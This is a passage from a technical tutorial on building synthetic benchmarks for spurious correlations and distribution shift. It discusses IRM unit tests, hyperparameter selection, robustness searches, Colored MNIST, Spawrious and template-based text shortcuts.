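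In the worked example, the model fitted on both features at $s^2=2$ had an error of 0.67 on data like its training data and 5.11 after shuffling, while the invariant predictor's error stayed at 2. Reversing the equation for $X_{sp}$ instead raised the fitted model's error to 9.56. Shuffling is a milder test than reversal, but it requires no decision about how far to reverse a mechanism, and it works on any dataset whose spurious columns are known.

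The oracle predictor is ERM trained on data whose spurious columns have also been shuffled. Those columns are useless in its training data, so it learns to ignore them. Since it uses the same model, optimizer and amount of data as the methods under test, its score shows what they could have reached by ignoring $X_{sp}$. A formula for the lowest possible error would be less informative because it would not show whether the training procedure can reach that error.

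### The scores

Aubin and colleagues compared ERM and IRM with AND-mask, which updates the model only in directions where the gradient has the same sign in most environments, and inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), which penalizes differences between the environments' gradients. They trained each method for 10,000 steps on 10,000 examples from each of three environments, using 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as λ that training doesn't learn). They kept the choice with the lowest validation error and repeated the whole procedure 50 times, with new data each time. Error on the shuffled test data is measured as squared error for the first problem and as a percentage for the other two.

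| Problem | Environment | ERM | IRM | AND-mask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 4.47 | 0.05 |
| | 2 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.39 | 18.46 | 11.27 |
| | 3 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 20.28 | 29.48 | 19.93 |
| Cows and camels | 1 | 40% | 43% | 42% | 43% | 0% |
| | 2 | 47% | 50% | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| | 3 | 40% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Small margin | 1 | 48% | 49% | 35% | 47% | 0% |
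| | 2 | 48% | 49% | 36% | 48% | 0% |
| | 3 | 47% | 48% | 32% | 46% | 0% |

On causes and effects, the raw errors are hard to compare across environments because the label's noise differs so much. ERM's error is 32 times the oracle's in the first environment but only 1.2 times in the third, although its excess over the oracle is larger in the third (4.29 against 1.57). A more useful score is the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that a method closes. IRM closes 90%, 76% and 69% of the gap in the three environments.

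On cows and camels, IRM's errors of 43%, 50% and 42% match those of a rule that follows only the landscape, which by the equations would be wrong on 42.8%, 50% and 42.2% of the shuffled examples. Always naming the more common animal would have done better, with errors of 30%, 50% and 30%. Computing the score of a purely spurious predictor in advance is worthwhile because it helps the tester recognize what a model has learned when its errors might otherwise look like guessing.

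The oracle makes no errors on this problem, even though its animal columns are just as small. The training procedure can evidently learn the large weights when the landscape doesn't provide an easier way to predict the label. Rescaling every column to variance 1, a common preprocessing step, would remove the difficulty from the unrotated version because it undoes the factor of 0.01. It wouldn't help in the rotated version, where every column mixes animal and landscape. Test results should therefore be reported with the preprocessing used.

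Rotation hardly affected IRM, but AND-mask did worse on the rotated small-margin problem, with errors of 45% to 49%, presumably because it compares gradients one coordinate at a time. On the unrotated version, its errors varied widely between repeats (±22 percentage points), so it probably solved some draws of the data and failed on others.

### More environments, later methods and different weights

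Aubin and colleagues also varied the number of environments from two to ten. On the small-margin problem, IRM and AND-mask came close to the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, as the theory in the previous section predicts. AND-mask no longer came close when the problem was rotated. On the cows-and-camels problem, ERM outperformed both methods at every number of environments, and IGA improved greatly as environments were added, but only without rotation. Adding spurious columns while keeping three environments did not hurt IRM on the causes-and-effects problem, where all environments differ in a single parameter, but it made every method worse on the small-margin problem.

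*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduces a later method that solves both classification problems. The method first computes the average input of one class in each environment. In the paper's model, these averages differ only along spurious directions, so the method keeps only the directions in which they do not vary and fits an ordinary classifier on them. A variant compares covariances instead of averages and in theory needs only two environments. On cows and camels, with or without rotation, both versions matched the oracle with few environments. On the small-margin problem, they matched it once there were more than five environments, while IRM needed more.

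The covariance variant requires the spread of the spurious features to differ between environments. It doesn't differ in the small-margin problem, so Wang and colleagues built a modified problem in which it does, and there the variant matched the oracle with two environments. The methods suit these problems unusually well because the data closely follow the model the methods assume, and the algorithm needs the number of invariant dimensions as an input. Still, their success shows that the training data contained enough information to solve the problems, so IRM's failures with the same number of environments are due to IRM itself.

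Whether IRM beats ERM also depends on the scale of the generator's weights, which the graph doesn't show. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) repeated the regression test in four settings, drawing the weights from one of two Gaussian distributions, G(0, 0.35) or G(0, 0.1). IRM beat ERM in all four settings with the larger weights and lost in all four with the smaller ones. Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 becomes unstable when the true weights are far from 1, the value at which it fixes its final predictor.

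Small weights also weaken the spurious feature, and Xiao and Madhyastha mention that a model then tends to ignore it. In the one-dimensional worked example with $s^2=2$, ERM puts 67% of its weight on the estimate of Y from $X_{sp}$. If the equation were $X_{sp} \leftarrow 0.1\,Y + N(0,1)$, that share would be 2%. ERM would then be almost invariant without a penalty, and adding one could only make it worse. Some of ERM's wins at the smaller scale may therefore have occurred because there was little to correct.

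### When the printed equations don't produce the printed scores

In the causes-and-effects problem, the oracle's errors should equal the variance of the label's noise. The label is the average of five noisy entries, so this variance is $5s^2/25 = s^2/5$, or 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4 for the printed values of $s^2$. But the reported errors are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93.

The numbers fit if 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are standard deviations instead of variances and the label is the plain sum of the five entries. The noise variance is then five times the squared standard deviation, or 0.05, 11.25 and 20. The match is close enough in all three environments to strongly suggest that the program that produced the results used these settings.

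The small-margin problem has a similar mismatch. With the printed variance of 0.1, the best rule on the invariant columns misclassifies 24% of examples, but the oracle's reported error is 0.00. Wang and colleagues, who reused the original implementations of the competing methods, give 0.1 as the standard deviation. That would reduce the error to 1.3%, which is much closer but would still round to 0.01 rather than 0.00.

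Rebuilding the causes-and-effects data from the printed equations would make the problem look easier than it is. An error of 0.5 in the third environment would look 40 times better than the published oracle's error, but it would be worse than the oracle's error on the rebuilt data. The training environments would be less diverse, with noise variances that differ by a factor of 20 instead of 400. In the one-dimensional version, ERM would put 55% of its weight on the spurious feature, compared with 68% under the settings that fit the published scores.

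Equations in a paper leave room for such slips, since the 0.1 in $N(0, 0.1)$ can be a variance or a standard deviation, and a scaling factor is easy to add or drop in one place only. The program that generated the data is unambiguous, and Aubin and colleagues published theirs, so readers can settle the question. A designer should publish the generator, its random seeds and the oracle's scores together, so that anyone who rebuilds the data can check whether it matches the original.

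### Checks before testing a method

Most mistakes of this kind show up in a few regressions on the generated data. The table gives the expected results for the worked example with two training environments, $s^2=0.1$ and $s^2=2$, and 10,000 examples from each.

| Check | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Regress Y on $X_{inv}$ in each environment | Slope 1 in both, within about 0.02 | The environment changes the average label for a given $X_{inv}$ |
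| Variance of the errors in that regression | 0.1 and 2 | A standard deviation in place of a variance, or a wrong scaling factor |
| Regress Y on $X_{sp}$ in each environment | Slopes 0.17 and 0.80 | The training environments are too similar |
| Regress $X_{sp}$ on Y and $X_{inv}$ together | Coefficients 1 and 0 | The program computes $X_{sp}$ from the wrong variable |
| ERM's error on shuffled test data | 0.44 and 3.84 | The spurious feature is too weak to matter |
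| The oracle's error on the same data | 0.10 and 2 | A bug, too few samples or poor optimization |

The fourth check tests an independence that follows from the graph. $X_{inv}$ and $X_{sp}$ are d-separated given the label, so when $X_{sp}$ is regressed on Y and $X_{inv}$, the coefficient on $X_{inv}$ should be close to 0. If the program had computed $X_{sp}$ from $X_{inv}$ rather than from Y, the coefficients would be 0 on Y and 1 on $X_{inv}$. A larger graph implies many independences, and a designer who tests them all at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm for every twenty independences that hold. With large samples, even a negligible dependence can be statistically significant, so the size of the coefficient matters more than its p-value. Linear regression can also miss a non-linear dependence, and detecting one requires a more general test. If the dataset is rotated,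 the designer should run these checks before the rotation.

In a useful test problem, ERM must fail and the oracle must succeed. If ERM does as well as the oracle, other methods have nothing to improve on. If the oracle also fails, the problem is hard for reasons unrelated to the shift, so a poor score is weak evidence that a method can't find invariant features.

### Choosing hyperparameters

In the cow program, a model that classifies by landscape is right on 85% of held-out pictures from the training countries, and one that classifies by shape is right on 75%. Suppose that IRM produces the landscape model at a low λ and the shape model at a high one. If we choose λ by accuracy on the training countries, we get the landscape model, even though IRM was designed to find the shape model. Accuracy in the test country would select the shape model, but measuring it requires labelled data from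 a distribution that is supposed to be unknown.

The linear unit tests select models using validation data from the training distribution, where the spurious columns are not shuffled. Some of IRM's failures on these tests could therefore come from model selection rather than from its objective. The published errors are not enough to distinguish between these two causes.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the way hyperparameters are chosen matters. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn and trying 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and chose among the settings in three ways. Accuracies on Colored MNIST are percentages averaged over its three environments.

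| Data for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The first row can be explained by how often colour agrees with the label, which is 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. When the 10% environment is in the training data, colour is nearly useless on the pooled data, and the best model follows shape and scores 75%. When the 10% environment is held out for testing, the best model on the pooled data follows colour and scores 10%. These three scores (75%, 75% and 10%) average 53.3%, and all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. Under this selection rule, they all behaved much like ERM.

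The second row is harder for every method. One of the three environments is used for testing and another is held out for validation, so each trial run trains on a single environment. IRM then has no second environment to compare with, and the settings that work best in these runs may not suit the final training on two environments.

When models are selected on test data, IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST. At least some of the 20 settings therefore led IRM to a nearly invariant model, but accuracy on the training environments could not identify it. The selection rule also changes the ranking over all seven datasets. IRM averages 69.2% against ERM's 68.9% with selection on test data, and 66.0% against 67.0% with selection on the training environments. IRM's small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM is ahead under both rules, by 70.7% to 69.0% with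 selection on test data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. They call selection on test data "oracle selection", which is unrelated to the oracle predictor above, and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They recommend that researchers who use it anyway say so and limit access to the test data. DomainBed limits each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment, one per hyperparameter setting, and evaluates only the final state of each training run. Without a limit, researchers could improve a method's score just by trying more settings, and in the extreme case they could train it on the test data.

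They also warn that the designer of a synthetic dataset knows in advance which features will generalize, and that using this knowledge in training defeats the purpose of the test. For example, randomly rotating the training images uses that knowledge if the dataset's environments differ by rotation. A validation environment with its own designed shift raises the same problem. Setting $p_E=0.5$ in a validation country would make the shape model easy to recognize, but a method tuned that way uses information that someone with field data may not have.

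### Searching a range of shifts

Shuffling and a test country with $p_E=0.1$ each test only one shift. A model may do well under that shift and badly under a similar one, or fail only under a shift too extreme to be likely. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) defines a range of shifts and searches it for the one under which the model performs worst.

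They describe a shift in a binary variable by adding a number δ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In the cow program, the landscape matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data, a log-odds of 1.73. The landscape rule's accuracy falls below the shape rule's 75% when δ is below −0.64. In the test country, the landscape matches the label 10% of the time, which corresponds to δ = −3.93. A tester who considers |δ| > 2 implausible would report a worst-case accuracy of 43% for the landscape rule.

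With several shifting mechanisms, δ is a vector with one entry for each adjustable log-odds. The **parametric robustness set** contains every distribution $P_\delta$ with δ inside chosen bounds, and the tester looks for the highest average loss in it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \lambda}\; E_\delta\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Here λ is the largest allowed size of the shift. All other factors of the distribution stay as they were, as in any intervention.

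Their main example is a model that predicts disease from a laboratory test. Half the patients are sick (Y = 1). Doctors order the test (O = 1) for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order itself is evidence of disease. That evidence changes if a hospital changes its testing policy. The test result L is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones.

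Under these equations, the model is right for 75% of patients. Lowering the log-odds of testing by 2 for everyone reduces testing to 27% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, and accuracy falls to 61%. Raising them by 2 reduces accuracy only to 69%, and a small increase slightly improves accuracy. If the shift is unbounded, the worst policy is to test all healthy patients and no sick ones, which gives 15% accuracy, but no hospital would do that. Thams and colleagues point out that another approach, which searches for the fraction of patients for whom the model performs worst, yields this same policy whenever the fraction is below 27%.

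The bound also affects which predictor looks best, because a predictor that is safe against arbitrary interventions can be a poor choice when the plausible ones are small. In this example, a model that ignored the order and the result would have the same accuracy under every testing policy, but that accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. The model that uses the unstable evidence is better for any uniform change in the log-odds of up to 2.

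The search can use training data alone. One way is importance sampling, which multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A few examples with very large ratios can then dominate the average, and maximizing it over many parameters is difficult. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the training distribution by a quadratic function:

$$E_\delta[\ell] \approx E[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

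When a shift changes the log-odds of a single binary variable W, with parents Z, by the same amount for everyone, g is the average covariance of the loss and W among examples with the same Z. In the laboratory example, g compares the model's errors on tested and untested patients with the same disease status. H is a similar covariance, with the squared deviation of W from its mean in place of W. The tester can compute both from the loss on each training example, without access to the model. There are efficient algorithms for maximizing a quadratic function within a ball.

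The approximation is good only for small shifts. When the log-odds of testing fall by 1, it gives an accuracy of 68.7%, close to the 69.2% from the equations. When the log-odds fall by 2, it gives 55%, while the equations give 61%. It still gets the direction right, showing that less testing is worse than more.

For a larger test, Thams and colleagues sampled attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick according to a causal graph, used an image generator to produce matching artificial faces, and trained a classifier to predict gender. The graph had 31 adjustable log-odds. Trying only three values for each would take about 600 trillion combinations, so an exhaustive grid search is infeasible even for a designer who can sample data under any combination.

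With λ = 2, the quadratic search found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average across 100 simulated validation sets, compared with 88.9% for importance sampling. The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for importance sampling. For the shifts it selected, importance sampling gave an estimated accuracy of 82.1%, almost seven points too low, probably because its search favored shifts where the estimate was noisy. The quadratic estimate for the shifts selected by the quadratic search was 86.3%, about one point too low.

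A typical worst case raised the share of bald people among older women from 5% to 11% and lowered it among young men from 38% to 21%. This shift was more harmful than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Such a result is more useful than a single test score because it shows which associations the classifier depends on. With λ = 8, accuracy dropped by 23% on average, so the choice of bound matters a great deal and has to be based on knowledge of the application.

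The designer of a synthetic dataset can use the quadratic search to find a candidate shift, then sample from the shifted equations to measure the true loss, as Thams and colleagues did with the faces. The method requires the shifting attributes to be in the data and the way pictures look given their attributes to stay the same. Every shifted distribution contains the same values as the training distribution, with different probabilities, so the search can find the worst correlation shift within its bounds but not a diversity shift, such as a cow standing on snow when the training data contain only grass and sand.

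## Turning graph variables into images and text

In the worked regression and the unit tests, each variable was a column that the learner could read directly. An image classifier sees only pixels, and a language model sees only words. The designer therefore needs one more equation after those of the graph,

$$X = g(X_{inv}, X_{sp}),$$

where g is the *rendering function*, the program that turns the sampled variables into a picture or a text. In the cow program, g would draw the chosen animal in the chosen landscape.

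### What the rendering function must preserve

The graph guarantees that $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ is the same in every environment, but this is useful only if a model can get $X_{inv}$ back from the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues state the condition as the existence of a function $\tilde g$ that undoes the rendering for the invariant component, whatever the spurious component is:

$$\tilde g\big(g(x_{inv}, x_{sp})\big) = x_{inv} \quad \text{for all } x_{inv}, x_{sp}.$$

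The guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM) covers only linear mixtures. An attempt to extend it to non-linear functions, which include practically every way of making an image, failed.

A stable predictor can exist even if the image doesn't show the landscape, $X_{sp}$, but the dataset is then useless as a test, because a model can't rely on a landscape that isn't in the image.

Losing part of $X_{inv}$ does more harm than adding noise. If dunes hide the animal in half of the cow program's sand pictures, a model that uses only the animal's shape has three possible outputs: cow, camel and no visible animal. The third output occurs only on sand, so it indicates the landscape even though the model uses only the animal's shape. The chance of the label "cow" given that output is therefore 20% and 10% in the two training countries and 90% in the test country.

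The renderer can also add information that the graph leaves out. If the program saves the second country's pictures with stronger compression, it adds an unlisted arrow from E to X. If it draws the animal slightly larger whenever the label is "cow", it adds one from Y to X, which is worse because a model could then predict the label from the size and pass the shifted test without recognizing an animal. To check for this, the designer can train a model on pictures with random landscapes. Shape alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so a clearly higher score on fresh pictures shows that something else in them is leaking the label.

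*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang et al., 2023) uses a small example to show that a model can be stable across environments and still miss anomalies. Normal points have two equal coordinates and a third that records the environment. A model that keeps only the first coordinate is perfectly stable, but it gives the normal point (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same value. If a renderer dropped the second coordinate, no model could tell these two points apart.

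### Colored MNIST

The red and green digits of Colored MNIST show the whole procedure on a small scale. Arjovsky and colleagues make each example in four steps:

1. Take an MNIST digit and give it class 0 if it is between 0 and 4, and class 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the class with probability 0.25. The result is the label Y.
3. Flip the label with probability $p$ to get the colour code. The value of $p$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
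4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

For example, a handwritten 3 has class 0. If the noise flips its label to 1, the program will probably paint the digit red, because the colour depends on the noisy label, as the landscape does in the cow program.

This renderer is simple enough to check by hand. A program can store the picture as two grids of 28 × 28 pixels, one for red and one for green, then put the digit in one and leave the other empty. Adding the grids gives the original digit, so the colouring loses no information about the digit, and the colour can be identified by checking which grid is empty.

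A predictor that uses only the digit is right whenever step 2 did not flip the class, and one that uses only the colour is right whenever step 3 did not flip the label.

| Environment | Digit only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $p=0.2$ | 75% | 80% |
| Training, $p=0.1$ | 75% | 90% |
| Test, $p=0.9$ | 75% | 10% |

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training environments and averaged the results over ten runs. Their oracle was a network trained with ERM on greyscale versions of the images.

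| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The best rule based on digit and colour is right on 85% of the pooled training data, so the network trained with ERM must also have memorized some of the noisy labels to reach 87.4%.

The test scores also give a rough estimate of how much each network used the colour. In the test environment, digit and colour indicate different labels in 70% of the pictures. A network that reads both without error scores 10% if it always follows the colour in those pictures and 75% if it always follows the digit. On this scale, the ERM network followed the digit in about 11% of the disagreements and the IRM network in about 88%, so IRM greatly reduced the reliance on colour but did not remove it.

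The frequencies of digits and labels are the same in all three environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method that matches the distribution of features given the label could therefore, in principle, do as well as IRM. To tell the two approaches apart, a designer would have to make some digits more common in one environment than in another.

### Why later scores for IRM are near 50%

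In their wider hyperparameter search, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 51.8% for IRM, averaged over three held-out environments, whereas the original 66.9% is for the environment with reversed colours alone. Salaudeen and Koyejo used a variant of the same test suite and report a score for each environment.

| Method | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
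| ERM | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| IRM | 72.4% | 72.8% | 10.0% | 51.7% |
| ARM | 81.9% | 74.5% | 10.2% | 55.6% |
| TCRI | 54.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% | 55.9% |

On the reversed colours, IRM's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 10.0%, exactly what a rule based only on colour would score. Both studies chose IRM's final model by its accuracy on the training environments, which favours models that rely on colour. The size of the search does not explain the drop.

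Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got an average of 70.2% for IRM when they selected models on test data. If its scores on the two easier environments were again near 73%, it must have scored about 65% on the reversed colours, close to the original result. Salaudeen and Koyejo ran IRM at its default settings with the same kind of selection and got 51.0% on the reversed colours, against 26.5% for ERM. The original result therefore seems to be real when models are selected on test data.

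The average also hides differences between environments. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM), which adjusts the model to each new environment, scored 81.9% where the colour matches the label 90% of the time. The digit alone cannot give more than 75%, so ARM must have used the colour there, and like the other methods it failed when the colours were reversed. Salaudeen and Koyejo's TCRI has by far the best worst-case score, but a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

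### The same digits from other graphs

A designer can keep the red and green digits but change how the program chooses their colour. In the published version, the colour depends on the label. It could instead depend on the digit's true class, before noise is added to the label. Or a hidden variable C could influence both label and colour. For example, C could equal 1 in 25% of cases and reverse the label in those cases, while the colour code copies C with flip probability $p$.

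| What determines the colour | Digit alone | Colour alone, in the three environments | Best rule on pooled training data, at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy label | 75% | 80%, 90%, 10% | 10% |
| The digit's class | 75% | 65%, 70%, 30% | 75% |
| The hidden variable C | 75% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 10% |

If the digit's class determines the colour, the digit is fully informative, and ERM learns the stable rule given enough data. It may fail on a small sample because colour is much easier to learn than handwritten shape.

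With the hidden variable, colour alone does not help predict the label in any environment, but colour and digit together indicate whether C reversed the label. A network that uses both is correct 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing. A designer who checked only the correlation between colour and label would miss this shortcut. Colour is a confounded attribute here, so a penalty that requires independence given the label would work against the stable rule.

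Selection can also reproduce the distribution of Colored MNIST. The program picks each picture's colour by a coin toss, then keeps the picture with probability $1-p$ if its colour code matches the label and with probability $p$ otherwise. This keeps about half of the pictures.

### Pasting and recombining photographs

In Waterbirds, the dataset from the CACM experiments with birds pasted onto backgrounds, waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land, so the graph again has an arrow from label to background.

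Pasting lets the designer put the same bird on both backgrounds and change nothing else, which is an exact intervention on the background. However, the bird's cut edges, lighting and size may not fit the scene. This matters little if it affects all combinations equally, but if one kind of bird has rougher outlines, a model can use them to predict the label. Carvalho and colleagues use Waterbirds as a real-world test, although its shift is designed.

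*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) identifies other faults in Waterbirds. The dataset has only two classes, so guessing does well, and a method that minimizes the loss on the worst group already reaches 90.5% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The paper also cites a finding that balancing the two classes removes most of the difficulty. Some errors attributed to backgrounds may therefore come from models predicting the more common bird too often.

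Salaudeen and Koyejo create a correlation between image style and class without editing any pictures. They use PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The task is to distinguish dogs, guitars, houses and people from elephants, giraffes and horses. In one environment, the first group consists of cartoons and the second of paintings. Another environment reverses this, and a third contains only photographs.

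ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8% when tested on the two environments where style is linked to the label, below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 97.6% when tested on the photographs. In that case, the two training environments link style and label in opposite directions, so style is nearly useless on the pooled data and ERM relies on the objects. The better version of TCRI scored between 62% and 65% in all three test environments, which made it more stable than ERM but about 33 points less accurate on the photographs.

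People drew or photographed every picture in this dataset, so the pictures have no traces of editing. But the designer can't show the same dog as a cartoon and as a painting, and cartoon dogs may differ from painted ones in more than style.

### Rendering from known factors

A 3D graphics program gives the designer complete control over a scene. For *3DIdentBox*, Bizeul, Daunhawer and colleagues (2023) used Blender to render a teapot under a spotlight against a coloured background. The dataset extends two earlier collections of similar scenes, 3DIdent and Causal3DIdent, from single pictures to pairs. Nine numbers between −1 and 1 determine each scene: two rotation angles and three coordinates for the teapot, one angle for the spotlight, and the hues of the teapot, spotlight and background.

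The two pictures in a pair share three of these factors. Three others are noisy copies from one picture to the next, and the remaining three do not carry over at all. In six of the twelve datasets, structural equations also connect the factors. One of them includes

$$\text{teapot hue} := \text{spotlight hue} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{teapot } z := \text{background hue} + \text{noise},$$

with the noise cut off so that every value stays between −1 and 1. Each dataset has 250,000 training samples and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

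The same nine numbers always produce the same picture. Bizeul and colleagues describe the rendering as invertible, which would satisfy the condition on g. Hues and angles are a small exception. Their ranges cover a full circle, so −1 and 1 produce the same picture. If a model predicts −0.99 when the true value is 0.99, the visual difference is tiny, but the squared error is close to its maximum. To avoid this, a designer can use the sine and cosine of the angle as prediction targets, or sample from only part of the circle.

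The collection is meant to test whether a learner recovers the factors behind a picture, so it has no class label or shifted test set. Bizeul and colleagues report no model scores, but they publish the generator, so others can change its equations. For example, a designer could define the label as whether the teapot stands left or right of centre, flip that label 25% of the time, and make the background hue follow it with probability $p_E$. This would have the same structure as the cow program, with the teapot's position in place of the animal's shape.

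Using the two pictures of a pair as two environments without further changes would be a mistake. The teapot is always metallic in the first and rubber in the second, so texture would also depend on the environment.

### Generating photographs from prompts

Text-to-image models produce more realistic pictures than Blender scenes of a teapot, but the designer has less control over the result. The Spawrious benchmark of Lynch and colleagues contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). A program fills in a template with a breed, a setting, a fur colour, a pose and a time of day, and passes the text to the image generator Stable Diffusion. A second model captions each picture, and the program keeps only those whose captions contain keywords such as "dog".

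The **one-to-one** datasets pair each breed with its own place. In the easy version, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training environment are in the desert and 3% are on the beach. In the second, 87% are in the desert and 13% are on the beach. The other three breeds have the same percentages, with jungle, dirt or snow in place of the desert. In the test data, each breed appears in a place that was paired with a different breed in training.

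Lynch and colleagues expect methods like IRM to use the change from 97% to 87% to identify the link as spurious. But IRM compares the distribution of the label given the features across environments, and for the background that distribution doesn't change. In both environments, every desert picture shows a bulldog, and a beach picture is equally likely to show any of the four breeds. A classifier that uses only the background therefore satisfies IRM's condition, with an accuracy of about 98% in the first environment and 90% in the second.

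The frequency of each background does change, and CORAL, which requires features to have the same mean and covariance in every environment, can detect that. The published scores fit this explanation. The table shows test accuracies for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The first two columns are averages over three difficulty levels.

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many | Hardest many-to-many |
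|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.1% | 65.2% | 58.7% |
| IRM | 75.6% | 68.3% | 60.9% |
| GroupDRO | 77.8% | 67.3% | 60.9% |
| MMD-AAE | 75.6% | 64.8% | 54.4% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 82.8% | 72.6% | 68.9% |

On the one-to-one datasets, IRM scores the same as ERM, while CORAL scores eight points higher. CausIRL, which like CORAL penalizes differences between feature distributions, does about as well as CORAL. But this penalty doesn't fully explain the gains, because MMD-AAE also compares feature distributions and gains almost nothing with this network. With the smaller ResNet-18, MMD-AAE had the best average of all the methods.

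The **many-to-many** datasets tie pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest one, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on the beach in the first training environment and in snow in the second, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and then in the desert. In the test data, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. A network that used the background to choose the pair and the dog's shape to choose the breed within it would be right every time in both training environments and wrong every time in the test.

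Nothing in the training data penalizes this strategy, because the link between pair and place is perfect in both environments. The strategy would score 0%, so ERM's 58.7% means that the network often relied on the dog anyway. A method can improve on that only if something other than this training data favors shapes over places. Pretraining may do so, since ImageNet includes dog breeds.

All methods scored 98–99% on new pictures from the training environments. The generator must have drawn the two breeds in each pair distinctly, because even in the hardest dataset the background can't separate them. The errors under shift also suggest that the models relied on the backgrounds. In the hardest one-to-one dataset, for instance, ERM's most frequent error was to label dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds stood in snow, where most of the training labradors had been.

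The main risk with this kind of renderer is that it has learned correlations from photographs. It may draw a dog with thicker fur in the snow than on a beach, which would add an arrow from $X_{sp}$ to $X_{inv}$ that isn't in the designer's graph. The caption filter also introduces selection. If the captioning model tends to miss small dogs in the jungle, the remaining jungle dogs will be larger on average than the beach dogs. Each combination of breed and place has 3,168 pictures, so the filter can't change how often a breed appears in each place, but it can change what the dogs look like there. Checking captions for a keyword like "dog" also doesn't confirm the breed.

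Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels empirically rather than from theory. They searched through combinations of breeds and places and graded them by how badly a network trained with ERM did. The levels may therefore depend as much on which breeds and places that network confuses as on the structure of the correlation.

### Tying an attribute to a label in text

In text, the attribute can be a topic, a tone, a set of words or sentence structure. The designer correlates it with the label in the training texts and breaks that correlation in the test texts. Veitch and colleagues did this with clothing reviews by altering common words. Writing the texts from a template gives more control.

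In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tied sentence structure to the kind of fact a sentence expresses. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database based on Wikipedia, with 17 relations like "country", "genre" and "occupation". Each relation had one template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentence for "country" says that the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second, which the model has to supply. The researchers wrote two versions of each template, had Claude Sonnet write the rest, and corrected the results by hand.

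They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such examples. To break the link between a fact's area and its template, they tested the model on, for example, a fact about countries written in the template for genres. They also reworded the templates in four ways. Synonyms keep the structure and the meaning, antonyms keep the structure but change the meaning, random words keep only the sequence of parts of speech, and a paraphrase keeps only the meaning. Each cell gives the accuracy with the fact's own template, then with one from another area.

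| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonyms | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonyms | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Random words | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

Swapping the template lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points compared with the training wording, and the largest model's score fell the most. The antonyms had little effect, so the models made little use of the sentence's information about the two items.

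Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models associate syntax with subject area, but the row for random words makes this less certain. The sentences in that row have the same sequence of parts of speech as the training sentences, so accuracy should have stayed high if the sequence alone triggered the answer. Instead, it fell to between 13% and 24%, so the models evidently needed familiar wording as well as structure.

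The neutral wording can also make questions ambiguous. To avoid giving away the subject area, every template describes the two items only as related. For a film, the correct answer could then be its director, genre or country, and only the template used indicates which. A model that uses the template to identify the question has not necessarily learned a shortcut. With the templates swapped, some questions may have had no single correct answer.

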